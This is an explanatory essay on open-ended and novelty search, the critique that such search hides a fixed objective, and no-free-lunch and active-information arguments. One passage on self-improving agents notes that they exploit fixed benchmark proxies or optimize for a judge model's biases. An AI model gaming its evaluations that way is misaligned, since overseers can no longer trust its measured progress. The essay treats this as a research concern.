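# Does Open-Ended Search Have a Hidden Objective?

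## What open-ended search is and why its critics suspect a hidden goal

Open-ended search is computer search with no final goal at which it would stop. Its designers want it to keep finding things that are both new and interesting, such as robot gaits, pictures, virtual worlds and computer programs, for as long as it runs, roughly as living nature and the history of technology seem to have done. Many of its methods come from evolutionary computation, which copies variation and selection from biology. The field still lacks a rigorous definition of open-endedness, according to *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026). Open-ended search is usually contrasted with search for a fixed objective. An objective is a criterion for scoring candidates, and the search favors those with higher scores.

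Critics doubt that the contrast holds. Any program of this kind has to select some results over others, using a rule that a person wrote before the program started. Whether this objection matters depends on how the parts of such a search work together.

### Search by variation and selection

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, 2008) introduced one of the best-known open-ended methods, using a small simulated robot that has to cross a maze. The robot is controlled by a neural network, a web of simple units with weighted connections. The network reads six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that act as a compass towards the exit, then outputs one signal for turning and one for driving. Every network that could control the robot, however badly, is a *candidate*. There are far too many candidates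 to try them all, so the program starts with a population of simple networks, tries each one, picks parents among them, makes slightly altered copies of the parents and tries the copies.

The *encoding* is the format in which the program stores a candidate. Here it is a list of units and connections, and a mutation can change a weight, add a connection or add a unit. The encoding determines which controllers the search can express and which are one mutation apart. The *domain* is the world in which candidates run, including its walls, physics and time limit. *Evaluation* turns what happened in a run into something the program can compare, usually a number, and *selection* is the rule for choosing which candidates have offspring based on that result.

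In an ordinary, objective-based search, the score measures closeness to a goal. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley's objective-based comparison used *f = b − d*, where *d* is the robot's distance from the exit when time runs out and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive.

This scoring works in an empty room, but it can fail when walls block the direct path. Suppose the exit is 10 metres due north of the start, and a corridor runs straight towards it but ends at a blank wall 1 metre short. The only route to the exit goes 8 metres west before turning north. With *b* at 20, a robot stuck at the end of the corridor scores 19, and one that never moves scores 10. A robot that reaches the first corner of the correct route is almost 13 metres from the exit and scores about 7, less than the robot that never moves. The program breeds from the stuck robots, and small changes to them mostly lower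 their scores, so the search stays in the corridor.

Researchers call this *deception*, meaning that improving a score leads away from the goal it was meant to serve. The corridor's end is a *local optimum*, a place where every small step lowers the score. The engineer could fix this case by scoring the walking distance left along the true route, but she would need to solve the maze first to compute that distance.

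"Deceptive" has an older, narrower sense, which goes back to David Goldberg in 1987: a problem is deceptive if its good small building blocks do not combine into the best solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) widen the term to cover any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. This makes "hard problems are deceptive" nearly true by definition, so one still needs separate evidence that the score caused the failure. They also report that specialists disagreed about deception. Some thought its importance was exaggerated, while another concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging.

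Engineers have plenty of remedies, such as protecting variety in the population, scoring several objectives at once, letting candidates compete against each other, or training on a series of easier tasks first. Lehman and Stanley grant that all of these sometimes work. They object to training on easier tasks because someone has to know the right ones in advance, which is also the problem in the maze. Competition can supply fresh challenges without that knowledge, but in practice the candidates often stay mediocre or cycle through the same strategies.

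### One turn of an open-ended loop

Novelty search, the method of the 2008 paper, changes surprisingly little. It keeps the maze, the networks and the mutations, and replaces the score. One turn goes like this:

1. The program picks a parent and makes an altered copy. What the copy can be depends on the encoding, which the designer chose.
2. The copy drives around the maze until its time is up. The designer chose the maze too. In some later systems an *environment generator* produces new worlds during the run, and then the designer chooses the generator.
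3. The program reduces the run to a few features, the *behavior description*. Lehman and Stanley kept only the place where the robot ended up. Speed, route and number of collisions drop out, and two robots that finish in the same corner count as the same even if they got there by different roads.
4. The program compares this description with those in an *archive*, a store of past results, and gives the robot a novelty score according to how far it lies from its nearest neighbours there and in the current population. Other systems put an *interestingness judge* at this point, either a person who picks what she likes or a language model that stands in for her.
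5. If the novelty score clears a threshold, the robot enters the archive. This is the admission rule. Some systems use a *minimal criterion* instead, a pass-or-fail condition such as being able to survive.
6. The highest-scoring robots become parents, and the loop starts again.

The selection rule does not include the maze's exit. The experimenters check whether each robot has reached the exit so that they know when to end the run, but the result doesn't affect which robots breed. A robot that crashes into a wall no earlier robot has hit does as well as one that makes progress toward the exit. Once the program has used up the easy ways of being different, robots have to stop crashing to do something new.

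Searching without an objective could still be hopeless, since there are endlessly many networks to try. Lehman and Stanley suggest that it is not, because a robot with two motors in a walled maze can only end up in so many places, and a huge number of different networks lead to each one. The domain constrains the search, as the objective used to. They offered this as grounds for optimism, but a critic could also cite it as evidence of a hidden goal.

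### From artificial life to a book about objectives

The idea came out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, where researchers had been building worlds whose inhabitants had no task beyond surviving and reproducing. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray published in 1992, self-copying programs compete for the resources of a virtual computer. In several runs, parasites appeared, followed by immunity to parasites. In PolyWorld, from 1994, simulated creatures in a flat landscape began to flock and forage, although nobody had programmed either behavior. According to Lehman and Stanley, such worlds produced new forms and behaviors for a while and then slowed down. A later world, Geb, passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution but still came nowhere near the variety of nature. Researchers commonly concluded that the worlds needed more lifelike detail.

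Lehman and Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, concluded instead that if the aim is a steady supply of new forms, a program can reward newness directly, without imitating nature. They acknowledged that this breaks with the more accepted view in artificial life, that an open-ended system must keep producing *adaptive* traits, not merely new ones. The concession matters because a new trait can be useless.

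In Lehman and Stanley's hardest maze, novelty search reached the exit far more often than a search aimed at the exit did. Three years later, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they generalized this result into the thesis that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". Their 2015 book for general readers, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, applies the thesis to science funding and children's schooling. In 2017, they and Lisa Soros presented open-endedness as a neglected grand challenge in *Open-endedness*, an essay for the publisher O'Reilly. They argued that evolutionary algorithms had become better at solving particular problems but still did not go on inventing indefinitely.

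Lehman and Stanley argue that the intermediate results that lead to a distant goal, which they call stepping stones, seldom resemble the goal. A score for closeness to the goal rewards resemblance, so it gives the stepping stones no credit, and the more distant the goal, the more of them a search can miss. Their favourite example, which appears in FoAM's reading notes on *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, is that the first computers ran on vacuum tubes, though the people who developed the tubes were not thinking about computers.

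Lehman and Stanley also argue that a single fixed goal can't sustain endless invention, because the search either gets stuck, if the goal is deceptive, or reaches the goal and ends.

The book's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It accepts modest objectives, about one stepping stone away. It also accepts that individuals have their own goals, but argues that inventive systems such as science or art have no single goal for the whole. It does not promise that novelty search will reach a named distant target, and says that probably nothing does so reliably.

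The historical cases are weak evidence because anyone can pick them with hindsight. They show that some great inventions had unplanned ancestors, but not how often planned programmes succeed. Better evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like and can carry on from each other's work. Its records let researchers trace a picture of a car back to ancestors that looked nothing like a car. Lehman and Stanley report that when Stanley and a colleague set finished Picbreeder images as targets, the same algorithm with the same encoding could not breed them again effectively. Visitors who tried for a particular kind of image also often failed. But the algorithm's targets were all pictures that people had already stumbled upon, so the test covered only how to reach such pictures, not ambitious goals in general.

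Critics also dispute what counts as having no objective. The book's examples include Elvis Presley and his band, who found a new sound while fooling around. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) objects that the band did have an objective, which was to record a good song. On this view, innovators have goals, but much higher-level goals than those engineers write into optimization problems.

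### The suspicion

According to the *hidden-objective critique*, an open-ended search moves the fixed objective into another part of the system instead of removing it: the behavior description, the admission rule, the judge, the encoding or the domain. A designer fixed these in advance, and they limit how open the search can be.

The charge is easy to understand in the maze, where Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it ended up because, they said, what matters in this task is reaching a certain location. They also advised that the measure of novelty, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, use that advice to argue that if a person has to supply the behavior description, then what the search explores, the diversity it achieves and the reward it ends with all depend on that person's beliefs. *Meta-Diversity Search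 in Complex Systems* (2023) compares a single behavior description to a fitness function, since each limits the region a search will reach. The domain is suspect too, because according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), experience had shown that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

Some builders of open-ended systems say much of this themselves. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a search for simulated worlds that keep producing new images, and says that its formula "outsources the subjectivity" to the model that represents the images, which takes the place of an observer. In 2008, Lehman and Stanley were willing to call novelty the objective of their search. By 2011 they listed "novelty is an objective too" among the common complaints and rejected it, arguing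 that novelty favours no particular part of the search space and that what counts as novel changes with what the search has already found.

The argument now matters well beyond evolutionary computation because some researchers hope to build AI agents that improve themselves without limit, in some cases by rewriting their own code. Such agents need a way to tell better versions from worse ones, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that optimizing a fixed proxy for quality encourages the agent to exploit it, and that benchmarks saturate. Benchmarks also cover only tasks with a formal test of success. A model acting as judge can assess other tasks, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that the agent may end up optimizing for the judge's biases.

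Open-ended search looks like a way for agents to outgrow fixed benchmarks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) draws on earlier work, citing both the 2015 book and the 2017 essay, and *Hyperagents* (2026) defines open-endedness as continual invention "without a fixed objective or predefined end". If the critics are right, such an agent has only replaced a test that anyone can read with a criterion hidden in its design, perhaps without the designers noticing, and its progress will level off once it has exhausted that criterion. According to *Hyperagents*, most existing self-improving systems do still rely on fixed, handcrafted rules for how they improve.

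## What would count as a hidden objective

"Objective" has at least four meanings in this debate, and writers on both sides switch between them, sometimes within one sentence. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018), which uses novelty search to map what a computing material can do, describes the method as having no explicit task-objective "other than to maximise novelty". Maximising novelty is itself an objective in one sense, so the description makes sense only if the word changes meaning halfway through.

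### Four senses of the word

The maze robot can illustrate all four.

- A target is a region of the search space that someone could point to before the run, such as the set of controllers that reach the exit.
- A score is any function that selection maximizes. Closeness to the exit is one, and novelty is another.
- A bias is any built-in preference that makes a search find some things sooner than others. The maze program starts from simple networks, so it tends to meet simple behaviors before complex ones.
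- A purpose is what the designer wants from the whole exercise, for instance a robot that can leave the maze, or a fair comparison of two methods.

In the search that rewards closeness to the exit, all four coincide, so engineers seldom need to separate them. They differ in novelty search, which has a score and a bias but no target in its selection rule. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes novelty search as identical to a standard evolutionary algorithm except that the novelty metric replaces the fitness function. As for the bias, Lehman and Stanley say in *Abandoning Objectives* that their search proceeds in order from simple to complex, while an ordinary search goes from low fitness to high.

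The same paper describes a search with no objective except finding new behaviors, says that the search "explicitly maximizes novelty", and later suggests combining it with ordinary fitness by treating novelty and fitness as separate objectives. Each statement is fine in one of the senses of "objective", but a critic can quote them together to make the position look confused.

Bias is too broad a sense of "objective" to help the critics. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is best on every problem, so any method that does well on a problem has a bias that happens to suit it. If every bias counts as an objective, every search has one. Purpose is a different sense, but nobody can identify it from the code, because two people could run the same program, one to solve a maze and the other to see what turns up. Raisbeck and colleagues find that methods using novelty search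 usually fit their definition of a learning algorithm, except possibly for the part about what the method is for.

### Fixed and bounded

A criterion is fixed if its rule stays the same for the whole run. It is bounded if some attainable result satisfies it so well that nothing further would count as progress. The two properties are independent, so a rule written down in advance can still be unbounded.

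Distance to the exit is both fixed and bounded, since a robot standing on the exit cannot improve its score. A program that breeds players for a board game might score each one by how often it beats the best players found so far. This rule is also fixed, and the score cannot exceed 100 percent, but the skill needed to reach 100 percent keeps rising. When one player beats everyone in the pool, copies of it join the pool. It does no better than break even against those copies, so only a stronger player can reach 100 percent again.

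Whether a criterion is bounded depends partly on the domain. In noughts and crosses, two players who have learned perfect play will always draw. In chess, nobody knows what perfect play looks like, so players can keep meeting better opponents for much longer.

The reverse case is just as easy to construct. An engineer who trains a robot on ten graded tasks changes the objective nine times, but the training still ends when the robot passes the tenth task.

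An unbounded criterion doesn't guarantee progress. Lehman and Stanley note that in contests between evolving populations, one side can get so far ahead that the other stops adapting to it. Their walking experiment shows a stall with a much simpler score. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to get as far as it could, and its score was the square of the distance covered, with no finishing line. More than 40 percent of the runs that rewarded distance converged on gaits of fewer than four steps. Better walks were possible, since the best robot bred for distance covered 6.8 metres and the best one bred for novelty covered 13.7. The search got stuck while the score could still rise, which is a different failure from reaching a score's upper limit and needs a different remedy.

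### The critique in premises

With these distinctions in hand, the hidden-objective critique can be laid out as an argument:

1. Any search that does better than chance has to select, and selection needs a criterion.
2. Someone chose that criterion before the run.
3. A criterion chosen in advance is a fixed objective.
4. So open-ended search still has a fixed objective, and has only moved it.

Premise 1 needs "objective" only in the sense of a score, and defenders of open-ended search mostly grant it. In O'Reilly's *Effective mechanisms for searching the space of machine learning algorithms*, Stanley says that there are principled ways to explore without an objective, and that they are not random. An experiment backs him up. Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes and ran three kinds of search on each, ten times over: one bred for closeness to the exit, one bred for novelty, and one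 picked parents at random as a control. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either of the others, so its criterion was doing real work. (All three got worse as the mazes got harder, and none of them reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps.)

However, a criterion need not be a score. *Review Essay* (2026), a discussion of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, notes that the book treats survival and reproduction as a constraint on living things rather than their objective. Like any minimal criterion, this constraint doesn't rank the candidates that pass, so selection has nothing to maximize. Premise 1 holds only if "criterion" also covers filters like this.

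Premise 2 is a historical claim, and it is plainly true of novelty search, since a person wrote the distance measure and set the number of neighbours by trial. More general measures do not remove the choice. One alternative compares robots by their raw actions in a set of situations, but Raisbeck and colleagues point out that someone still has to pick the situations and decide how much each one counts. The premise is less certain for Picbreeder, where visitors brought their own conflicting tastes and nobody had written those down. Even where the premise holds, it shows only that a person influenced the search, not that the search is directed at a goal.

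In premise 3, "objective" could mean a score or a target. If it means a score, the premise is trivially true, because a score is just a fixed rule for ranking things. But the conclusion is only damaging if "objective" means a target. Lehman and Stanley's complaint was always about targets, which either mislead a search or end it once they are reached. So the argument establishes that there is a fixed score, but the step from there to a fixed target is unjustified. Critics who go on to predict that progress must level off make a second unjustified step, because they assume that whatever is fixed is also bounded.

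A critic can repair the argument by showing that a particular score, combined with the behavior description, the encoding and the domain, pushes the search towards a region that someone could have named beforehand, or that the score eventually stops driving the search. Either may well be true of a given system, but the critic would need evidence about that system, because the general argument from premises 1 and 2 doesn't establish either claim.

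### Lehman and Stanley's reply

Lehman and Stanley responded to the charge in 2011, in a short passage of *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* headed "Novelty as an Objective". They write that objectives in evolutionary computation have for many years described areas of the search space towards which evolution should go. Novelty doesn't fit that description, because it favors no particular part of the space and is relative and constantly changing. It is also largely unrelated to the experiment's actual goal. They expect people to go on arguing about the word, but they think scientific language should help draw distinctions. They suspect that non-objective search got so little attention because researchers had grouped very different incentives under one name.

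A small example shows how a novelty score is relative and changes over time. Suppose robots can stop anywhere along a 10-metre corridor, and the novelty score is the average distance to the two nearest entries in the archive. The archive holds stops at 1, 2 and 3 metres. A robot that stops at 6 metres is 3 metres from one neighbour and 4 from the other, so it scores 3.5. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5. Once the archive also holds stops at 6 and 6.2 metres, the robot at 6 metres scores 0.1 and the one at 2.5 still scores 0.5, so their order reverses. A score for closeness to a fixed point would always rank the two stops in the same order.

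A score for a target is a function *f(x)* of the candidate *x* alone, while novelty is a function *ρ(x, A)* of the candidate and *A*, the behaviors seen so far. The critics are right that *ρ* stays fixed, and Lehman and Stanley are right that the ranking of candidates changes as *A* changes. Much of the disagreement arises because each side focuses on a different one of these facts.

Still, the reply claims a little too much. The search "favors no particular part" of the behavior space, but Lehman and Stanley say in the same chapter that the novelty metric determines what that space is and biases the search in its own way. Novelty is also not always as unrelated to the goal as they suggest, since a robot in a walled maze can end up in only a limited number of places, and the exit is one of them.

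Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, raises a harder problem. He argues that novelty search looks aimless because people watch individual candidates, when it is really building an archive. In his account, its "true goal" is an archive whose entries spread over the whole space without crowding one another, and simplified versions of the algorithm can converge on one. Such an archive is something like a target because someone could describe it before the run, even though no single behavior is a target. The 2011 reply doesn't cover this case because it concerns only where individual behaviors lie. The archive is still an odd target, since no finite archive could complete it in a space without limits.

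### Goals stated at a high level

In *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, Adobe researcher Aaron Hertzmann uses the Beatles as a second example from artistic practice, alongside Elvis Presley. In January 1969 the Beatles had a few weeks to write, record and perform a new album. Paul McCartney improvised on his guitar in the studio until the core of a melody and a chorus emerged, and the band then tried different ways of refining it into "Get Back". At one stage they considered making it a protest song about anti-immigration policies. Hertzmann remarks that if they had released that version, many listeners would have inferred that the song began with the message, when in fact the song came first.

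He distinguishes the band's goal of writing a good song, which it had from the start, from the apparent intent of the finished song, which may emerge late or never. Similarly, in his own hobby painting, he set out to make a realistic watercolor of a building in Oxford, got frustrated, added ink outlines, and ended up pleased with a picture in a style he hadn't planned. Both cases support his view that creators do have objectives, but only very high-level ones.

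This conflicts with Lehman and Stanley less than it seems to. "Write a good song" is a purpose, and it also works as a rough score if the band keeps what sounds good and drops what doesn't. It is hardly a target, because nobody at the start of that January could have identified the region of possible songs that contained "Get Back". Hertzmann agrees that the result was unplanned, and Lehman and Stanley accept, in the book he is criticizing, that individuals have goals. But he does seem right that the musicians had a purpose in exploring, and the book's phrase about "having no objective" obscures this.

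The objection is stronger against software, because a program cannot act on a vague wish until someone turns it into a procedure. Hertzmann suggests treating vague goals as "underspecified problems", in which the program searches over the style and specific aims of a painting as well, and a model of human perception helps evaluate the results. The program would then have no fixed target, but its results would still be scored. A trained model also applies the same standard until someone retrains it, whereas a band's idea of a good song can change within a month.

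He also doubts that anyone has turned open-ended search into an algorithm distinct from optimization. He says that novelty search applied to path planning is essentially a variant of RRT, a route-planning method from 1998. This isn't quite a fair description of the maze experiment, since Lehman and Stanley stress that their program is looking for a neural network that can steer a robot, not a path through the maze. But he is right that novelty search still optimizes a score.

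### Can anything be called an objective afterwards?

Lehman and Stanley use Elvis's studio session as an example of having no objective. Hertzmann agrees with them about what happened in the studio but uses it as an example of having one. This suggests the awkward possibility that any process can be described afterwards as maximizing something.

Any run of a search can be described as maximizing some function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of events in that run and 0 to every other sequence. The same is true of a run that chose parents by tossing a coin, and of a stone rolling down a hill. If critics mean only this by a hidden objective, their claim is true of every possible search and therefore uninformative.

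The claim has content only if someone can state the function without first looking at the outcome, and if the function rules some outcomes out. The novelty score meets both conditions. It is in the code before the run starts, and it implies that robots which crash in a certain corner will lose their advantage once the archive has filled up around that corner. So if "objective" means a score, the critique is true of novelty search and has content, though it is weak. Wiegand's account of the archive also meets the conditions, because he measured how well his archives covered the space and the measurements could have contradicted it. "The band was trying to write a good song" is empty if "good" means whatever the band decided to keep, but not if other people could judge what is good without knowing what the band kept.

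### Three tests

What remains is a set of questions to ask about each part of an open-ended system, from the behavior description to the judge.

*Is it fixed before the run?* A part counts as fixed if its rule stays the same, even when the scores it produces keep changing, as novelty scores do. If the rule can change, we have to ask whether a second rule governs the change and who wrote that second rule.

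One test for a hidden objective is whether some part of the search favors a region that someone could name in advance. The region has to be named before the results are known, because otherwise whatever the search found could be redescribed as its objective. It also has to be narrower than everything the encoding can express, or every search would qualify. A good way to check is to swap the part for another, predict where the search will now go, and see whether it goes there.

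*Can it be used up, so that the search stalls?* The walking robots stalled with much better gaits still to be found, so a stall alone is weak evidence that the criterion has been used up. It would help to know whether fresh starts and longer runs end in the same place, and whether another method can still find results that the criterion would reward.

A part of the search is a hidden objective, in the sense the critics need, if it is fixed, steers the search toward somewhere in particular, and can be used up. A part that is fixed and steers the search but can't be used up is better called a bias. One that is fixed and can be used up but doesn't steer the search is a limit, which may matter just as much in practice. Distance to the maze's exit meets all three conditions, although it is an explicit objective. The novelty score is fixed and favors no region within its behavior space, and whether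 it can be used up depends on how large that space is. A robot in a 10-metre corridor soon runs out of new places to stop, but in a maze with no outer wall it can always find another. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search no longer reliably reached the exit when the maze had no outer wall.

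## Whether any search can do without built-in preferences

Novelty search didn't use the exit to select candidates, but the maze's outer wall helped it get there, so some of its success came from the maze. More generally, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, averaged over all possible problems, no search rule has any advantage over picking candidates at random.

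### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem concerns a finite set *X* of candidates and a finite set *Y* of values. A problem is a function *f* that gives every candidate a value, so there are |*Y*| to the power |*X*| possible problems. A search algorithm *a* tries a candidate, sees its value, and may use everything it has seen so far to choose the next one. It never tries a candidate twice, or if it does, the repeat doesn't count as a trial. Write *d* for the list of values seen after *m* trials, in order. Then for any two algorithms *a₁* and *a₂*,

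Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a₁*) = Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a₂*),

where the sum runs over all possible functions. So if every function is equally likely, each list of values has the same chance of turning up, whichever algorithm does the searching. Any measure of performance that depends only on the list comes out equal too. The result also holds for algorithms that make random choices.

Averaged over all functions, a program that climbs uphill finds high values no faster than one that walks downhill. A method that beats random search on some class of problems must do worse than random search on the rest.

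In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that drawing a function at random from all the possible ones is the same as rolling a separate die for each candidate. The values already seen then carry no information about the values still to come, so it can't matter which candidate the program tries next. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other. He considers the no-free-lunch theorem correct but banal.

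### Three candidates and two behaviors

If three candidates, A, B and C, can each have the value 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions assigning values to them. A fixed search rule tries A and then B. An adaptive rule tries A, then B if A's value was 1 or C if it was 0.

| Values of A, B, C | Fixed rule sees | Adaptive rule sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
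| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible lists appears twice in each column. If the aim is to find a 1 within two trials, both rules succeed on six of the eight functions. When only C has the value 1, the adaptive rule finds it and the other rule doesn't, and the reverse is true when only B has the value 1.

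The same table can also illustrate novelty, though Wolpert and Macready's paper doesn't use it this way. Suppose 0 means that a robot ends up in the left room and 1 means that it ends up in the right room. Two trials find one behavior for four of the functions and two behaviors for the other four, so the average is 1.5 under both rules and any other rule. With *n* equally likely behaviors and *m* trials, the average number of different behaviors found is *n*(1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*m*). A hundred trials in a world with a hundred behaviors therefore find about 63 of them on average, whether the program breeds from the most novel robots or the least novel.

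Although its score favors no particular behavior, novelty search therefore relies on the built-in assumption that altered copies of an unusual robot are more likely than other candidates to behave unusually. Where that assumption is false, rewarding novelty doesn't produce more novelty.

Wolpert and Macready's first theorem applies to novelty search even though its scores change during the run, because the function from robots to behaviors stays the same. Their second theorem covers problems that change over time and gives the same equality when averaged over all the ways a problem could change, but it isn't needed here.

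In their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley cite the no-free-lunch theorem to show that no general cure for deception can exist, and they conclude that it becomes important to consider searches without a fixed objective. The theorem does rule out a general cure, but it applies equally to novelty search, so it gives no reason to prefer novelty to an objective. Their case has to rest on evidence that the problems people care about have the structure that novelty search exploits. The maze experiments are such evidence, but only for mazes.

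### When the theorem fails

Real problems are not drawn at random from all possible functions. Suppose A and B are one mutation apart and always behave alike. Only four of the eight functions remain (000, 001, 110 and 111). A preference for skipping close relatives now helps, because a program that tries A and then C finds 1.5 behaviors on average, while one that tries A and then B always finds one.

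In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out exactly which sets of functions the theorem holds for. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the candidates always produces a function in the set. Their result, as Igel and Toussaint state it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, is that all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. The set of four functions above is not closed, because swapping the values of B and C turns 001 into 010, which is not in the set.

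Closed sets are rare. With three candidates and two values, shuffling doesn't change how many 1s a function has, so a closed set must contain all or none of the functions with a given number of 1s. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets meet this condition. With eight candidates, 511 of roughly 10^77 do. Igel and Toussaint's earlier paper, *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, also argues that the classes of problem met in practice are unlikely to be closed. For example, if similar candidates tend to have similar values, a shuffle that separates similar candidates destroys that pattern.

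Some small sets of functions are closed, meaning that shuffling the candidates only turns the functions into one another. Suppose a program knows that exactly one of the three candidates has the value 1, but not which one. The possible functions are 001, 010 and 100, which form a closed set, and every search rule finds the 1 within two trials in two of the three cases. Knowing that there is a single target therefore gives the program no reason to favor one rule over another. To have a reason, it must know something about where the target is, or about how the other candidates relate to it.

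*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that groups of algorithms differ in efficiency on some sets of functions closed under permutation and arithmetic operations. The study covers every way of assigning 0 or 1 to the 24 orderings of four items. Its results can't refute the No Free Lunch theorem, which has been proved, so one of the theorem's conditions must not hold here. The sets may not be closed under every shuffle of the 24 orderings.

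*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that repeated trials also break the theorem's conditions, and many practical programs do repeat trials. This makes the theorem less exact for real software, but repeating trials is hardly a way to search well without preferences, since a program that reruns a maze robot whose behavior it already knows mostly wastes a trial.

It is tempting to conclude that the theorem has no practical force at all. Wolpert and Macready anticipated this. They agree that no practitioner faces all functions with equal probability, but they point out that the mere existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm. Someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm, or else get lucky. They express this by replacing the equal weights with the actual probability P(*f*) of meeting each problem:

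P(*d* | *m*, *a*) = Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) P(*f*).

An algorithm does well to the extent that it produces good lists on the functions that are likely to come up. This is called being "aligned" with the problems. The algorithm's inductive bias is what it contributes to that alignment. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) studies one case and proves that a certain property of neighbouring candidates is enough for local search to beat blind search.

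### Free lunches in self-play

Wolpert and Macready later found a different kind of exception, which doesn't depend on knowing the problem. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) studies self-play, where a program plays training games and then sends one strategy, the champion, to face an opponent who picks the most damaging reply.

In their small example, the champion has two possible moves and the opponent has two replies to each. Each pairing has a payoff of ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff functions. Suppose that in training both moves met the same reply, and move 1 gave ½ while move 2 gave 1. Four of the 16 functions fit these results. The worst payoff for move 1 is ½ in all four, while the worst payoff for move 2 is ½ in two and 1 in the other two, an average of ¾. So a program that chooses move 2 does better on average than one that chooses move 1, even without any initial information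 about which function it faces.

The original theorem doesn't apply because it covers only measures computed from the values seen in training, and the champion's quality also depends on replies that weren't tested in training. How the program trains matters too. In another example, testing one move against every possible reply gave better results on average than testing every move against a single reply.

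This is a real free lunch, but it doesn't help someone who wants a search without any criterion, because the advantage exists only relative to a fixed criterion, the champion's worst payoff. Wolpert and Macready also show that the original no-free-lunch theorem holds in biological coevolution, where no champion goes on to a final contest, as long as the populations don't return to earlier states. Artificial worlds like Tierra are closer to this case than to the search for a champion.

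### Is a preference for simplicity enough?

Perhaps one very general bias would be enough for almost every problem. Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that real problems share a great deal of structure. They measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that produces a given piece of data.

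Almost all data are complex in this sense because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one bit string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. A function drawn at random from all possible functions is therefore almost certain to have no pattern that a search could use. Real data are much simpler. In the maze, for example, a modest simulator determines where every possible robot ends up, while a table of all those results would be astronomically long.

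Goldblum and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning on simple data. They are discussing learning from labelled examples, where the learner has to predict the missing labels. Search is harder in one respect, because a particular result can be extremely hard to find even in a world with simple rules, just as a lock with a simple mechanism can have a combination that is hard to find. But their argument does weaken the idea that every successful search must have had information about its particular problem built in, because a preference for simplicity is a bias that applies across many problems and doesn't specify a target in any of them.

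### Active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks turned the opposite suspicion into a formula. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that complex living things must be the work of an intelligent agent. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, propose a measure of how much help a search has had in finding its target. Let Ω be the space of candidates and *T* the target, which can be any subset of it. A single blind guess succeeds with probability *p* = |*T*|/|Ω|. If the actual search succeeds with probability *q*, its active information is

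*I₊* = −log₂(*p*/*q*).

In one example, a lock has five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Eight different guesses out of 100,000 combinations succeed with probability 0.00008, a difficulty of 13.6 bits. If someone knows that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, so the probability rises to 0.00256 and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The tip therefore provides 5 bits of active information. Active information can also be negative, as when a tip that halves the chance of success provides −1 bit.

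According to Dembski and Marks, when a search finds something difficult, the information that made this possible comes from the programmer's knowledge of the problem, not from the algorithm itself. Practitioners may be so used to that knowledge that they fail to notice it. This argument is close to the hidden-objective critique, but it also measures how much help the search receives. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), Dembski and Marks ask where that help comes from. A later theorem, which they proved with Winston Ewert, makes luck a poor explanation. A search drawn at random from all possible searches has an average chance of success of only *p*, so at most a fraction *p*/*q* of searches can have a chance of *q* or better. For the lock, that is at most one search in 32.

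### The replies

Häggström's 2005 paper is a reply to *No Free Lunch*, an earlier book in which Dembski used Wolpert and Macready's theorem against Darwinian evolution. Dembski argued that if the fitness of DNA sequences is like a random draw from all functions, evolution can do no better than blind search, and that if it isn't, a designer must have arranged it. The reply is also relevant to active information, because that argument starts from a uniform distribution too.

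Häggström rejects the first branch on empirical grounds. If fitness were drawn uniformly at random, changing one letter of a genome would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random. He observes that, given the human mutation rate, we would all be dead. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, and this clustering makes local search work.

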